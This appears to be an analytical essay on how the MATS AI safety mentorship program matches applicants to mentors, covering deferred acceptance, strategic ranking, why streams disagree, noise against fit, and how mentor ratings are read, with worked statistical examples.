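In its FAQ and on its application page, MATS doesn't name a matching algorithm or explain what happens when applicants' and mentors' preferences conflict. There are about 120 places, so staff could do the matching by hand. But a standard method exists for this kind of problem, and it shows why the choice of algorithm matters.

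### Stable matches

The smallest interesting case has two applicants and two mentors with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | Mentor 1 | Mentor 2 |
| Applicant B | Mentor 2 | Mentor 1 |
| Mentor 1 | Applicant B | Applicant A |
| Mentor 2 | Applicant A | Applicant B |

No match can give all four people their first choice. Gale and Shapley suggested that a match should at least be stable. A match is stable if no applicant and mentor would both prefer each other to what they got, whether that is another person, an empty place or no place.

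Both pairings are stable here. If A works with mentor 1 and B with mentor 2, both applicants have their first choice. Mentor 1 would rather have B, but B has no reason to switch. If A works with mentor 2 and B with mentor 1, both mentors have their first choice and no reason to switch. If mentor 1 preferred A, however, only the first pairing would be stable, because A and mentor 1 would be each other's first choice and both would be worse off apart.

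Gale and Shapley proved that a stable match always exists by giving a procedure for finding one, called deferred acceptance. It works like this when applicants propose:

1. Each applicant proposes to the mentor at the top of their list.
2. Each mentor provisionally keeps the best applicants who have proposed, up to the number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected applicant proposes to the next mentor on their list. Mentors compare the new applicants with the ones they are keeping, and may drop someone they kept earlier.
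4. The process ends when every applicant either has a provisional place or has run out of mentors. The provisional places then become final.

In practice, people only submit their lists and a computer does the proposing.

The result is stable because mentors replace an applicant only with someone they prefer. Suppose an applicant ends up with their third choice. They must already have proposed to their second choice, who rejected them for people the mentor liked better. The mentor could later have replaced those people only with applicants they liked even more, so the mentor doesn't want to switch.

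In the example, A proposes to mentor 1 and B to mentor 2. Neither applicant has a rival, so both get their first choice and the process stops. If mentors propose instead, mentor 1 picks B, mentor 2 picks A, and both mentors get their first choice. Gale and Shapley proved that everyone on the side that proposes does at least as well as they would in any other stable match.

MATS's old method was close to deferred acceptance with mentors proposing, because offers went out from the top of each mentor's list and applicants picked the best one they had. The main difference was that applicants had to give final answers before all the offers had gone out, so the result wasn't necessarily stable. If MATS now uses deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, the change has moved some advantage from mentors to applicants.

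The advantage is probably small. National Matching Services' *How It Works* cites research finding that changing which side proposes in the American market for new doctors would affect only about 0.1% of matches. MATS is a much smaller market, but it also has few conflicts to resolve. In summer 2026, streams other than Nanda's ranked fewer than 190 people a total of 257 times, so probably more than half of those people were on only one list. An algorithm can only place such a person in that stream or leave them unmatched.

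A stable match is usually valuable because people don't abandon it. *Two-Sided Matching Markets in the ELLIS 2020 PhD Program* (Mordig, Della Vecchia et al., 2021) cites evidence from the economist Alvin Roth that only stable matches are likely to last. This matters less at MATS, where a mentor and an applicant who wanted to switch would still need the program's money and permission. The better argument for stability there is fairness, because no applicant loses a place with a mentor to someone the mentor liked less.

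### A similar program that published its method

ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, runs a PhD program that faces much the same matching problem as MATS. In 2020, the program had about 500 applicants in the first round of matching. It used deferred acceptance three times, with students proposing each time. The first match assigned each student to three evaluators, the second arranged interviews, and the third matched students with advisors.

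Between the first two matches, professors rated students from 1 (best) to 4, or gave a 5 to good students who didn't suit them and a 6 to students who shouldn't be in the program. But when a MATS stream leaves an applicant off its list, the omission doesn't show whether the problem was fit or general ability.

ELLIS's matching also gave each student at most three interviews, so that less prominent applicants would have a chance, although professors could arrange more themselves. By contrast, the MATS applicant with five offers had a dozen interview invitations, which left each of those mentors with one fewer interview for someone else.

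Everyone who reached the final match at ELLIS got an advisor, and most got their first choice. Mordig and colleagues attribute this to the earlier stages, which had helped people work out what they wanted. But those stages had also removed many applicants, so the result doesn't measure how well the process served everyone who applied.

ELLIS let both sides update their rankings after the interviews. At MATS, applicants rank streams when applying to them, before mentors interview anyone, and the application page doesn't mention a chance to revise the ranking. Half an hour with a mentor can easily change an applicant's mind, so MATS would probably get better matches by asking for rankings again after the interviews, if it doesn't already.

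The standard method also assumes that a mentor can judge each applicant separately, which is often untrue of a mentor with two places. A mentor who wants one mathematician and one programmer might rank two excellent mathematicians at the top and end up with both. The mentor can't express "either of these, but not both" in a simple ranked list. One way to deal with such cases is to treat the algorithm's result as a suggestion that staff can correct by hand, as Mordig and colleagues did.

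### Is it best to rank truthfully?

If MATS uses deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, applicants should rank streams in their true order of preference. An applicant who ranks an ambitious choice first and is rejected has the same chance at their second choice as if they had ranked that one first, because mentors' places stay provisional until the end. If a mentor prefers an applicant who ranked the stream third, that applicant can take its last place from someone who ranked it first. Ranking more streams also doesn't reduce an applicant's chance of getting their first choice.

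National Matching Services gives the mentors' side of the market the same advice and claims that nobody can manipulate the algorithm. That is true of applicants but not of mentors. In the two-by-two example, suppose applicants propose and mentor 1 leaves A off the list despite finding A acceptable. A proposes to mentor 1, is rejected, and proposes to mentor 2, who prefers A and drops B. B then proposes to mentor 1, who gets their first choice. This is risky, because if mentor 2 had been unwilling to take A, B would have stayed with mentor 2 and mentor 1 would have had no one.

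If mentors propose, applicants can use the same tactic. Applicant A could get mentor 1 by listing only mentor 1, but would risk getting no place.

Under some other methods, ranking streams honestly can hurt an applicant more. For example, a program could fill each stream with people who ranked it first before considering anyone else. An applicant who ranked a very popular stream first and didn't get in might then find their second choice already full, even if its mentor would have preferred them to the people who got in. It can therefore make sense to rank a safer stream first.

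Ranking streams honestly is the sensible default for MATS applicants, though they can't be sure it is best because they don't know which matching method MATS uses. To gain from ranking strategically, an applicant would have to know the algorithm and guess other people's lists well, and leaving out an acceptable stream could lose them their only offer.

Applicants would also benefit from knowing whether mentors see their rankings. In the ELLIS program, professors could see which students had listed them and were more likely to rank those students in return. Gale and Shapley noted that applicants may reasonably fear that telling a college it is their third choice will hurt their chances. Keeping applicants' rankings private until mentors have submitted their own would remove that worry.

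### Who got their first choice?

*B2 — Stream–applicant matching* compares the streams that 108 people joined in summer 2026 with the preferences they had submitted.

| Position of the stream on the applicant's list | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on a list | 18 | 17% |

66 people, or 61%, joined one of their top three choices. *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, the overview of this group of analyses, gives the share as about 73%, apparently because it leaves out the 18 people in the last row. Many, and perhaps all, of those 18 hadn't submitted a list.

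Mentors can also consider people who didn't apply to them. For example, yeedrag, who didn't get into MATS in the previous round, got a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to.

Of the 90 people with lists, 40 got their first choice and 66 got one of their top three. If they had each ranked eight or nine streams, the average number that applicants applied to, and joined one of them at random, about 11 would have got their first choice and 32 one of their top three. Applicants' preferences and the final matches were therefore clearly related. This is only partly due to the matching process, because people tend to prefer streams that suit their skills, and mentors tend to want people with those skills. Many of the 24 who joined a fourth choice or lower probably had no mentors in other streams who wanted them.

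These figures cover only people who accepted an offer. At least 804 applicants reached mentors, so only about 5% of them joined their first choice. Most of the other 696 or so got no offer from any stream on their lists. The figures also leave out the 18 people who had offers but didn't accept them. If all 18 offers were from streams outside their top three, the share of offers from a top-three choice would have been 52% instead of 61%.

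A program could also improve this statistic in a way that leaves some applicants worse off. If MATS had refused to match anyone below their third choice, everyone admitted with a list would have joined a top-three stream, but 24 people who accepted a lower choice would have had no place.

### Projects assigned after admission

In MATS's megastream, mentors share one application, and scholars get their projects only after they arrive and spend about a week trying some out. Applicants can name mentors they would like to work with, and scholars can also pitch their own projects, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page. For autumn 2026, MATS also listed a separate Anthropic Stream that works almost the same way.

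A project's primary mentor makes the main decisions about it, though other researchers can join as co-mentors. MATS says assignments are based on scholars' interests and what they want from the program, but doesn't explain how it decides when too many people want the same project.

Scholars can judge a project much better after a week of work than from a paragraph on a website. Mentors also don't have to plan their projects months ahead, which is useful in a field that changes quickly. But scholars commit to the program before they know what they will be doing, and a mentor whose pitch interests nobody may get no scholars.

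yeedrag objects to this kind of arrangement at LASR, a London program that admits people, forms them into teams, and only then pairs the teams with projects. An applicant with a clear agenda could get in and find nothing they want to work on. The risk is smaller in the megastream, where dozens of researchers pitch, but someone who cares only about a narrow topic would still be safer applying to a mentor who works on it. MARS, another program yeedrag applied to, screens people first and then shows them the projects. yeedrag found none of them interesting, but at least learned this before accepting a place.

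Mentors can also share applicants less formally. When yeedrag applied to Astra's empirical track, a researcher at Google DeepMind interviewed them, but a different mentor accepted them. Individual mentors therefore had some say in admissions to that track, at least in that round.

### How many mentors should someone apply to?

The case for applying widely rests mainly on SPAR's success rates for fall 2025, which were higher for people who applied to more projects.

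If every application has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, someone who sends *n* applications finds a place with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the value of *p* that this formula implies when *n* is the midpoint of each range.

| Applications | Midpoint | Found a place | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% | 8.9% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 20% | 5.4% |
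| 6–10 | 8 | 33% | 4.9% |

The implied chance falls from about 9% to 5%, mostly between the first group and the second.

One possible reason is that mentors agree about which applicants they want. Suppose 60% of applicants have no chance with any mentor, and the other 40% have a 20% chance with each. The success rates for 1.5, 4 and 8 applications would be 11%, 24% and 33%, which is close to what SPAR reported. In this example, each person's eighth application is as good as their first, and the implied chance falls only because the formula assumes that all applicants have the same chance. There is some evidence of agreement at MATS, where applicants with higher composite scores tended to be ranked by more streams, although the correlation was only about 0.25.

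Applications may also become less careful. Someone with one weekend can write two careful applications or eight hurried ones, and will usually start with the projects that suit them best. Five applications with a 6% chance each give a 27% chance of at least one place, and eight with a 4% chance each give 28%, so the extra three would barely help.

The people in the three groups may also differ, which could distort the figures in either direction. Those who apply to many projects may be more committed and better prepared, or they may be less selective because they doubt their chances. At MATS, stronger applicants tended to apply more widely. *Part B* reports a correlation of 0.43 between applicants' composite scores and the number of streams they applied to. Once the analysis accounted for that score, applying to more streams made only a small difference to whether any stream ranked them.

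SPAR's figures therefore don't show that somebody who planned to apply to two projects would raise their chances from 13% to 33% by applying to eight. Some of the 20-point difference may come from differences between the people who send few applications and those who send many. The MATS result is a reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive for SPAR, which has no comparable central screening and whose projects vary greatly in popularity. SPAR could learn more by encouraging a random half of its applicants to apply to a few more projects and comparing the two halves' results.

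Which projects someone applies to probably matters more than how many. SPAR's most popular project that fall had 249 applicants, and its least popular had five. If each had taken two people, the average applicant's chance would have been under 1% at the first and 40% at the second. SPAR marks projects that have fewer applications, though it warns that those places can fill quickly once people notice. yeedrag recommends applying to about five projects, and not just those with famous mentors.

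MATS told winter 2026 applicants to apply to every stream that interested them. This is reasonable when most streams ask only for short answers. A good place to stop is the first project an applicant wouldn't want or couldn't write a decent application for.

### Choosing between mentors

Applicants who rank streams have to compare mentors they have mostly never met. Raymond Douglas wrote *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* (2023) as a guide to doing this after taking part in MATS that summer, where he saw how much scholars' experiences varied. Programs pick mentors much more for their research than for their mentoring, so he advises applicants to look into the mentoring themselves.

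He starts with what the mentor wants a scholar to do. Some mentors want an engineer to run their experiments, some want help developing an agenda, and others want someone who will find their own direction. He saw some scholars lose momentum at the start because they were waiting for instructions their mentors did not intend to give. Others got a ready-made project but wanted more freedom. Applicants should therefore decide how much responsibility they want before comparing mentors.

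Mentors differ in how long they meet with their scholars each week, how quickly they answer messages, and whether they will comment on a draft. Some mentors who lived in the Bay Area almost never came to the office, while Douglas's team had a mentor on another continent and still got more of their mentor's time than at least a quarter of the teams did. He found, though, that distance made it easier to hide a lack of progress, and he wished his team had treated their mentor less like a boss who needed reports.

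Feedback and standards are partly a matter of taste. Some people do well without praise, while others get disheartened. Some streams expected a publication and had scholars working late into the evening, while others were more relaxed. It also helps to know whether a mentor volunteers criticism, because a scholar with a quiet mentor may wrongly assume that everything is fine. Douglas also warns that some mentors belong to the same Berkeley social scene that scholars often join, with its parties, romances and old grievances, and that some handle the professional boundaries better than others.

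He thinks the best way to find all this out is to send former scholars a short message with specific questions. Several mentors added in the comments that applicants can also ask mentors directly. One fairly new mentor said they could offer regular time in the office, code reviews that senior mentors might be too busy for, and a collaborative atmosphere. They also warned that they would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to develop their own ideas from scratch. A description like this is much more useful for ranking streams than a list of publications. But former scholars' views deserve more weight, because mentors may not know how they come across.

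Another commenter thought applicants were fairly good at weighing research skill against mentoring skill but gave too much weight to connections and status. They also argued that beginners undervalue easy projects, such as repeating a published experiment with small changes, which can quickly make a beginner an expert on a narrow subject. A third commenter disagreed, at least about new graduate students at top computer science programs, who they thought tend to choose projects that are too safe. A beginner who has never finished a research project probably has more to gain from an easy one.

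Applicants can't research eight mentors this thoroughly before applying. It makes more sense for them to apply based on the published descriptions and message former scholars only about their top two or three streams. If a program sends only one offer, applicants should send these messages before submitting their rankings, because they won't have a second offer to compare.

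## Why do streams of one program decide differently?

One mentor can rank an applicant first while another in the same program turns that person down. The applicant who spent 31 hours on the summer 2024 MATS process received interview invitations from 12 mentors and offers from five. Another ten mentors received the applicant's answers to their questions but didn't ask for an interview. So at least 22 mentors could have chosen this person, and fewer than a quarter made an offer.

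The five offers still suggest that mentors agreed to some extent. One of the 12 was interviewing nine people for one place. If all 12 had been that selective and had decided independently, an average interviewee would have expected one or two offers, and would have got five or more less than 1% of the time. The other mentors may have been less selective, but most of them probably thought this applicant was better than average. Some of the seven who made no offer may have thought so too, since a mentor with one place who ranked the applicant second might never have had the chance to make an offer.

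### Four reasons for different decisions

Whether two mentors make different decisions about the same applicant depends on general ability, fit, noise and the number of places. General ability is whatever makes an applicant attractive to every stream. It can't make two streams disagree by itself, but it affects how close the applicant is to each stream's cut-off. Fit is how well the applicant suits a particular mentor and agenda. Noise is whatever would change if the same mentor reviewed the same application again, for example because the mentor was tired or had just read an outstanding application. The number of places and the number and strength of the other applicants determine how high an applicant has to score.

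In a simple model, a stream's score for an applicant is the sum of ability, fit and noise. Here is an invented applicant with an ability of 7 who applies to four streams:

| Stream | Ability | Fit | Noise | Score | Score needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Accepted |
| B | 7 | −2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | Rejected because of fit |
| C | 7 | +1 | −2 | 6 | 7 | Rejected because of noise |
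| D | 7 | +1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | Rejected because of places |

The applicant can't tell the three rejections apart. Stream B was right to say no, stream C made a mistake, and stream D would have said yes if it had had another place or if the other applicants had been weaker.

### Do mentors reject the same people?

If streams decided independently and every application had the same chance, applicants to many streams would nearly all do much better than applicants to a few. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* gives the actual results for 1,059 applicants in summer 2026. The last column shows the expected results if each application had the average 2.8% chance of a ranking, independent of the others.

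| Streams applied to | People | Ranked by at least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 6% | 4% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 19% | 11% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 18% | 20% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 27% | 30% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 30% | 40% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 23% | 53% |

People who applied to more than 20 streams did far worse than independent decisions would predict, even though their average composite score was among the highest. Mentors may have agreed about whom to turn down. Many of the applications may also have been a poor fit, since hardly anyone suits 26 streams, the average number in that group. People who applied to three to five streams did better than expected, perhaps because they chose streams that suited them or that had fewer applicants.

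If streams had decided independently, they would have ranked about 210 different people. MATS counted 189, though that may include people whom only Neel Nanda's stream ranked, and the 2.8% figure excludes that stream. So streams ranked the same people slightly more often than chance would predict.

Human employers may agree even less. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which researchers had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere very nearly as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. However, the applicants were fictitious and probably differed much less in ability than real MATS applicants, so the companies had less reason to favor the same ones.

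### What acceptance rates measure

In winter 2023–24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to Rocket and colleagues. The highest rate was more than 12 times the lowest, but the mentors may not have differed that much in strictness.

Suppose two mentors each have one place, grade applicants by the same standards and take the best one. If the first gets 38 applicants and the second gets three, their acceptance rates are 2.6% and 33%. Differences in popularity alone can therefore produce the whole range of acceptance rates.

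The effect on an individual applicant is even larger. Someone who is better than 90% of the people who apply to either mentor gets the place if all their rivals are weaker. The chance of that is about 2% with 37 rivals (0.9^37) and 81% with two (0.9²).

It is easier to judge a mentor's strictness from an acceptance rate when the numbers of applicants and places are also known. A mentor with a low rate who filled only one of three places was probably strict, but if there was only one place and the mentor filled it, the low rate might just reflect popularity. Rocket and colleagues don't give these numbers for individual mentors.

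Scores on the outside coding test give some evidence that mentors valued programming differently. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, and two mentors chose a disproportionate share of the accepted scholars with lower scores. One of the two later wished for applicants with more programming experience, so that mentor's choices apparently didn't match what the mentor wanted.

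The summer 2026 data give a rough idea of how much a stream's popularity affects the share of applicants it ranks. Across the 46 streams in MATS's comparison, that share ranged from 0 to 22%, and the number of applicants ranged from 51 to 396. If every stream had ranked the average number of people, between five and six, the share would still have ranged from 1.4% to 11%.

The 23 most popular streams ranked 1.8% of their applicants, and the other 23 ranked 4.8%. The gap exists mainly because the less popular streams had half as many applicants, though they also ranked slightly more people each. The rest of the variation comes from the length of the lists, which had up to 25 names. Streams with more places presumably submitted longer lists, and some may have added more reserves than others.

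Five of the 46 streams ranked nobody. At least one of them had dropped out of the program, according to *MATS fellow selection*, so an empty ranking does not necessarily mean that a stream was extremely strict.

### Who else applies

A mentor with fixed standards who never makes a mistake can still accept someone one year and reject an equally good applicant the next. Dong, Garg and Dean study why in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026). They measure a selection rule's "instability", which is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies. They prove that any rule that fills a fixed number of places has an instability of at least one.

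If a mentor takes the best people from a single ranking, a new applicant can displace only one person, the weakest of those who would have got in. A new applicant can affect more people if the mentor cares about combinations. Suppose a mentor has two places and ideally wants a mathematician and a programmer who can work as a pair. No good programmer applies, so the mentor rejects the mathematician and takes two generalists. If a good programmer then applies, both generalists lose their places and the mathematician gets in. The new application has changed three other people's results as well as deciding the programmer's own. In the worst case, counting the new applicant, the number of results affected is twice the number of places.

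Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with data from 199 New York City high school programs. They kept each program's rules fixed, trained a model on the 2021 applicants' results, and then gradually replaced those applicants with 2022 applicants. The model's predictions got worse, even for students it had been trained on, because those students now had different rivals. The predictions hardly worsened for programs with one ranking for everybody, but they worsened more for programs that filled some places from separate rankings, such as one each for students with low, medium and high grades.

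These schools followed written rules and usually had many places. When a MATS mentor has only one place, the result depends more on chance, because one strong rival can change it. A stream that rejected an applicant might therefore accept them next year, even if the mentor hasn't changed.

### Do streams disagree with the composite score?

The May 2026 analysis also compares each stream's list with the order in which the composite score would have put the same people. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

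ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two positions. Suppose a stream ranks five applicants in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the composite puts them in the order B, A, D, C, E. Four people are one position apart and E is in the same position, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Across the 25 MATS streams, other than Nanda's, that ranked at least five people, the correlations run from −0.60 to +0.88. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* interprets this as substantial variation, with some streams following the composite closely and others using different criteria. It recommends asking the streams with low correlations whether they see something the composite misses or rank people idiosyncratically.

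The lists are so short that this interpretation needs checking against chance. Twelve of the 25 streams ranked only five or six people, and the longest list had 24. If a stream's order had nothing to do with the composite, the correlation between them would be zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). That is 0.50 for five people, 0.33 for ten and 0.21 for 24. Averaging the squares of these standard deviations over all 25 streams and taking the square root gives an expected spread of 0.41, compared with an actual spread of 0.42.

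Chance could therefore produce nearly all of the variation, and it could also produce the extreme values. If all the lists were in random order, about two streams should have a correlation of −0.60 or lower, and two do. At least one stream would reach +0.88 about a third of the time.

These figures don't show that streams differ in how closely they follow the composite, but noise could easily hide real differences. If the true correlations varied between streams with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected spread would rise only from 0.41 to about 0.46, and 25 streams are too few to detect that change. The average correlation is +0.15, with a standard error of about 0.08, which is weak evidence that streams tend to put people with higher scores nearer the top.

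The analysis also lists the grade, such as mathematics or software engineering, that correlates most strongly with each stream's ranking, and suggests that this shows what mentors in the low-correlation streams care about. But with five grades for five people, at least one grade would have a correlation of 0.7 or more, positive or negative, about three times out of four even if the grades were unrelated to the ranking and to each other.

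The comparison is also limited to people whom the stream had already chosen. A mentor might rely heavily on the composite when choosing whom to list, then ignore it when ranking them. People with low scores also probably needed some other strength to make the list, and that strength could put them near the top. Both effects would make a stream seem to rely on the composite less than it did. Differences between families of streams are better evidence of differing criteria, because those regressions include unranked applicants.

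### Nanda's trainees

Nanda's selection process offers a more direct comparison, though a very small one. In summer 2026, 23 of his trainees also appeared in MATS's general pool, so both the composite and Nanda had assessed them. MATS's data show what happened to them:

| | Passed the central cut | Failed the central cut |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 9 | 14 |
| Average composite score | 2.87 | 2.12 |
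| Ranked by a stream | 5 (56%) | 8 (57%) |

Streams were as likely to rank trainees who failed the composite cut-off as those who passed it. But Nanda may have used his own process to rank the eight who failed, in which case their ranking shows only that he wanted people the composite would have cut. He takes about eight scholars, and streams ranked 13 of these trainees altogether, so either he listed some reserves or other mentors wanted some of them. The data don't show which. If other mentors ranked several of the eight, the case against the cut-off would be stronger, because more than one person would have disagreed with it.

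Nanda's judgments unsurprisingly differed from the composite, because he had watched these people do research, while the composite was based mostly on their past work. He may have recognized ability that the composite didn't capture, or he may have chosen people who suited his stream but few others. Some of the disagreement could also be random error in his judgments or in the composite.

The analysis concludes that the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. This is circular, because the composite set the bar. The analysis shows that these people had low scores, but not that the scores were right.

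With only 23 people, the two success rates could easily differ by 40 percentage points in either direction. All 23 had passed Nanda's demanding first stage, so the result doesn't show how many good applicants there were among everyone else who failed the cut. *MATS fellow selection* warns against reading much into this comparison. The comparison does show that passing the central cut and impressing a mentor who has watched someone work can be quite different things.

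### Is it unfair?

An applicant could reasonably complain that a program with one name and one application form should have one standard. Two equally good applicants can have very different chances because one chose a more popular mentor, and neither can know this in advance unless the program publishes the numbers. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 survey also wanted "Better coordination across streams."

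The usual reply is that varied judges protect unusual applicants. In the earlier example, eight independent reviewers almost never all reject a good applicant.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out a serious weakness in the argument that varied judges leave fewer people out. The argument assumes that each employer accepts everyone above a fixed bar. If the number of places is fixed instead, varied judges can change who is left out but not how many.

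In the paper's smallest example, two employers take turns hiring one person each from three candidates. If both employers use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings. If each employer has its own random ranking, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

So the reply has to be that varied judges are more often right about whom to leave out. Peng and Garg's model supports this, but it assumes that judges make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that human judges do, since people share a culture and many biases. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Mentors in AI safety often know each other and have worked in the same few places, so they could easily share a prejudice against unfamiliar backgrounds.

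Hedden and Raghavan also show that a shared score can lead to better hires than separate judgments if it combines the judges' information. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates in three ways: with one imperfect score, with a separate imperfect score for each employer, and with the average of those separate scores. Hiring by the average produced the best hires, the separate scores came close behind, and the single score did worst. This supports having several people assess each applicant, but not necessarily letting each mentor decide alone.

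Mentors at MATS want different qualities, so averaging reviews across all streams would miss an applicant who is ideal for one agenda but unsuited to the rest. Averaging two reviews within the same stream would avoid most of that problem.

A better argument for varied judges is that they try out different kinds of people. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most convincing objection to using a single algorithm. In another simulation, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If everyone shares information, they may never retry a good option that starts badly. Separate groups that don't share information are more likely to keep trying both, so their combined results identify the better option more often.

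When a mentor takes undergraduates or former traders, the program can learn how well such people do, but only if it collects the results and compares them across streams.

Differences among judges also make discrimination harder to find. The hiring algorithms that Bommasani and colleagues studied recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants overall, a gap too small to raise concern under the usual American threshold. But about one in ten individual positions had a gap large enough to do so. An average over all of MATS's streams could hide a similar problem, and most streams choose too few people in one cohort for a separate check to reveal anything. To find such gaps, MATS would have to combine data from several cohorts or from groups of similar streams.

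The complaint is weakest about fit, because a mathematician and a programmer have no reason to expect the same answer from a theory stream. Unequal competition is hard to avoid, since a program can't make every mentor equally popular. But the program could publish how many applicants and places each stream has, which would take almost no effort and help people decide where to apply.

Noise is the hardest to defend because it serves no purpose. It works a little like a lottery between people of similar merit, and some philosophers think lotteries are fair when people have equal claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this extends to people with unequal claims, which job candidates usually have. An unusually tired or hurried mentor also doesn't give equally good applicants equal chances, as a deliberate lottery would.

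### How a program could measure fit and noise

None of the published data can separate fit from noise, because nobody reviewed the same application twice for the same stream. A program could separate the two by having two people in each stream score the same applications without seeing each other's scores, the composite or any recommendation. Several streams would also have to score the same set of applications.

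In the simple model, both reviewers in a stream respond to ability and fit, but their noise is independent. Reviewers in different streams have only ability in common. If fit varies independently between streams and the amount of noise is similar everywhere, the correlations between reviewers' scores give the share of the variation that comes from each source:

- **Ability:** the correlation between reviewers in different streams
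- **Fit:** the correlation within a stream minus the correlation between streams
- **Noise:** 1 minus the correlation within a stream

For example, if two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.6 within a stream and at 0.4 across streams, ability would account for 40% of the variation, fit for 20% and noise for 40%.

Ten streams with two reviewers each could score 40 applications, which would take each reviewer less than seven hours at ten minutes per application. The correlation for any single pair would have a margin of about ±0.2, but the average over ten streams would be more precise. The sample should include some applicants with low composite scores, because reviewers tend to agree less when all the applicants are similar.

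Reviewers should score applicants before considering how many places they have. The program could then apply each stream's number of places to the scores and see how many of the differences in decisions came only from the number of places.

The test counts a prejudice as fit if both reviewers in a stream share it, and counts any difference in what they want from a scholar as noise. A mentor who runs a stream alone would need a colleague or former scholar as the second reviewer, or would have to score the same applications again some weeks later, when they might still remember them. The test would also miss any noise in interviews, unless two people interviewed the same applicants separately.

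MATS could use the result to decide what to change. If noise accounted for 40% of the variation, averaging two reviews would halve the variance of the noise and raise the correlation between a stream's scores and its true preferences from about 0.77 to 0.87. If noise were small and differences in fit were large, a second review would add little, and MATS would do better to help applicants find the streams that suit them.

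## Do mentors choose people who do well?

A mentor could make the same decision every time they read an application and still choose the wrong people. To find out, a program would need to know how rejected applicants would have done in the same stream, which it never observes. Some rejected applicants do well elsewhere, but their success partly depends on where they went.

Another problem is that the main measure of how well MATS scholars do is a rating by their mentor, who is usually the person who chose them. Mentors have some incentive to believe they chose well, and their ratings may repeat any bias in their choices. MATS also bases places in its extension partly on mentors' evaluations, so a mentor who wants to keep a scholar has a reason to rate them generously. Rocket, Gil and colleagues add in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that scholars may hide their problems from mentors because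 these evaluations affect who gets a place.

### Restriction of range

Even perfectly fair ratings would be hard to interpret, because they cover only the people who got in. Suppose eight people take a test, and we somehow know how well each would do in the program:

| Test score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

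Across all eight applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.90, so the test predicts performance very well. If the program admits the top four, the correlation among them is 0.60. If it admits the top two, the one with the lower score does better, so the test seems misleading. This effect is called restriction of range, which means that a measure predicts less well among people who are already similar on it. MATS gives it as one reason the composite score had almost no correlation with the megastream's engineering test.

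Mentors also let strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which can hide the value of both. Suppose performance is the sum of coding and research skill, and a mentor accepts three people who score 9 and 3, 6 and 6, and 3 and 9 in coding and research respectively. All three do equally well, so coding skill appears to make no difference among them, although each would have done worse with less of it.

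### Mentors' ratings

MATS mentors grade their scholars on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages the four grades for each scholar:

| Cohort | Scholars rated | Mean rating | Lowest quarter at or below | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 | 22% |
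| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 | 33% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 | 25% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 | 40% |

The analysis describes these ratings as remarkably stable and finds no clear improvement in cohort 9, when MATS added some central review. But cohort 9 has the highest mean and the largest share of high ratings. Mentors rated 40% of its scholars 8 or higher, compared with 26% in the other three cohorts combined. If the ratings were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred times. Because a generous mentor may rate several scholars, the ratings aren't independent, so this is weak evidence of a small improvement.

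The table can't show whether mentors should choose, because they made the final choice in all four cohorts and there is no group picked by a committee without them to compare. The mentors also changed from cohort to cohort, and those who stayed may have raised their standards as they saw better scholars. Rocket, Gil and colleagues warned in 2023 that mentors' judgments were not consistent with each other because mentors had different standards and priorities.

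In the 2025 debate with Habryka, Kidd cited mentors' ratings as one of several measures of technical ability that had consistently increased. The average ratings for the three cohorts before that debate rose and then fell, but they combine technical skill with knowledge and commitment, so they don't contradict him. Ratings of technical skill alone rose between the two earlier programs, from 7.0 in summer 2023 to 7.4 the following winter.

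The ratings also look generous. On the 2023 scale for technical skill, 5 meant average for a researcher in the field and 10 meant world class. The average rating of 7.0 would put the typical scholar, often a student, well above the typical researcher. That is possible in a young field with a very selective program, but mentors may also dislike giving people a 5. For 94% of scholars, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher. MATS's staff, however, expected that some of those scholars would never do research valuable enough to justify the mentoring, and thought they could have identified these scholars with better application questions.

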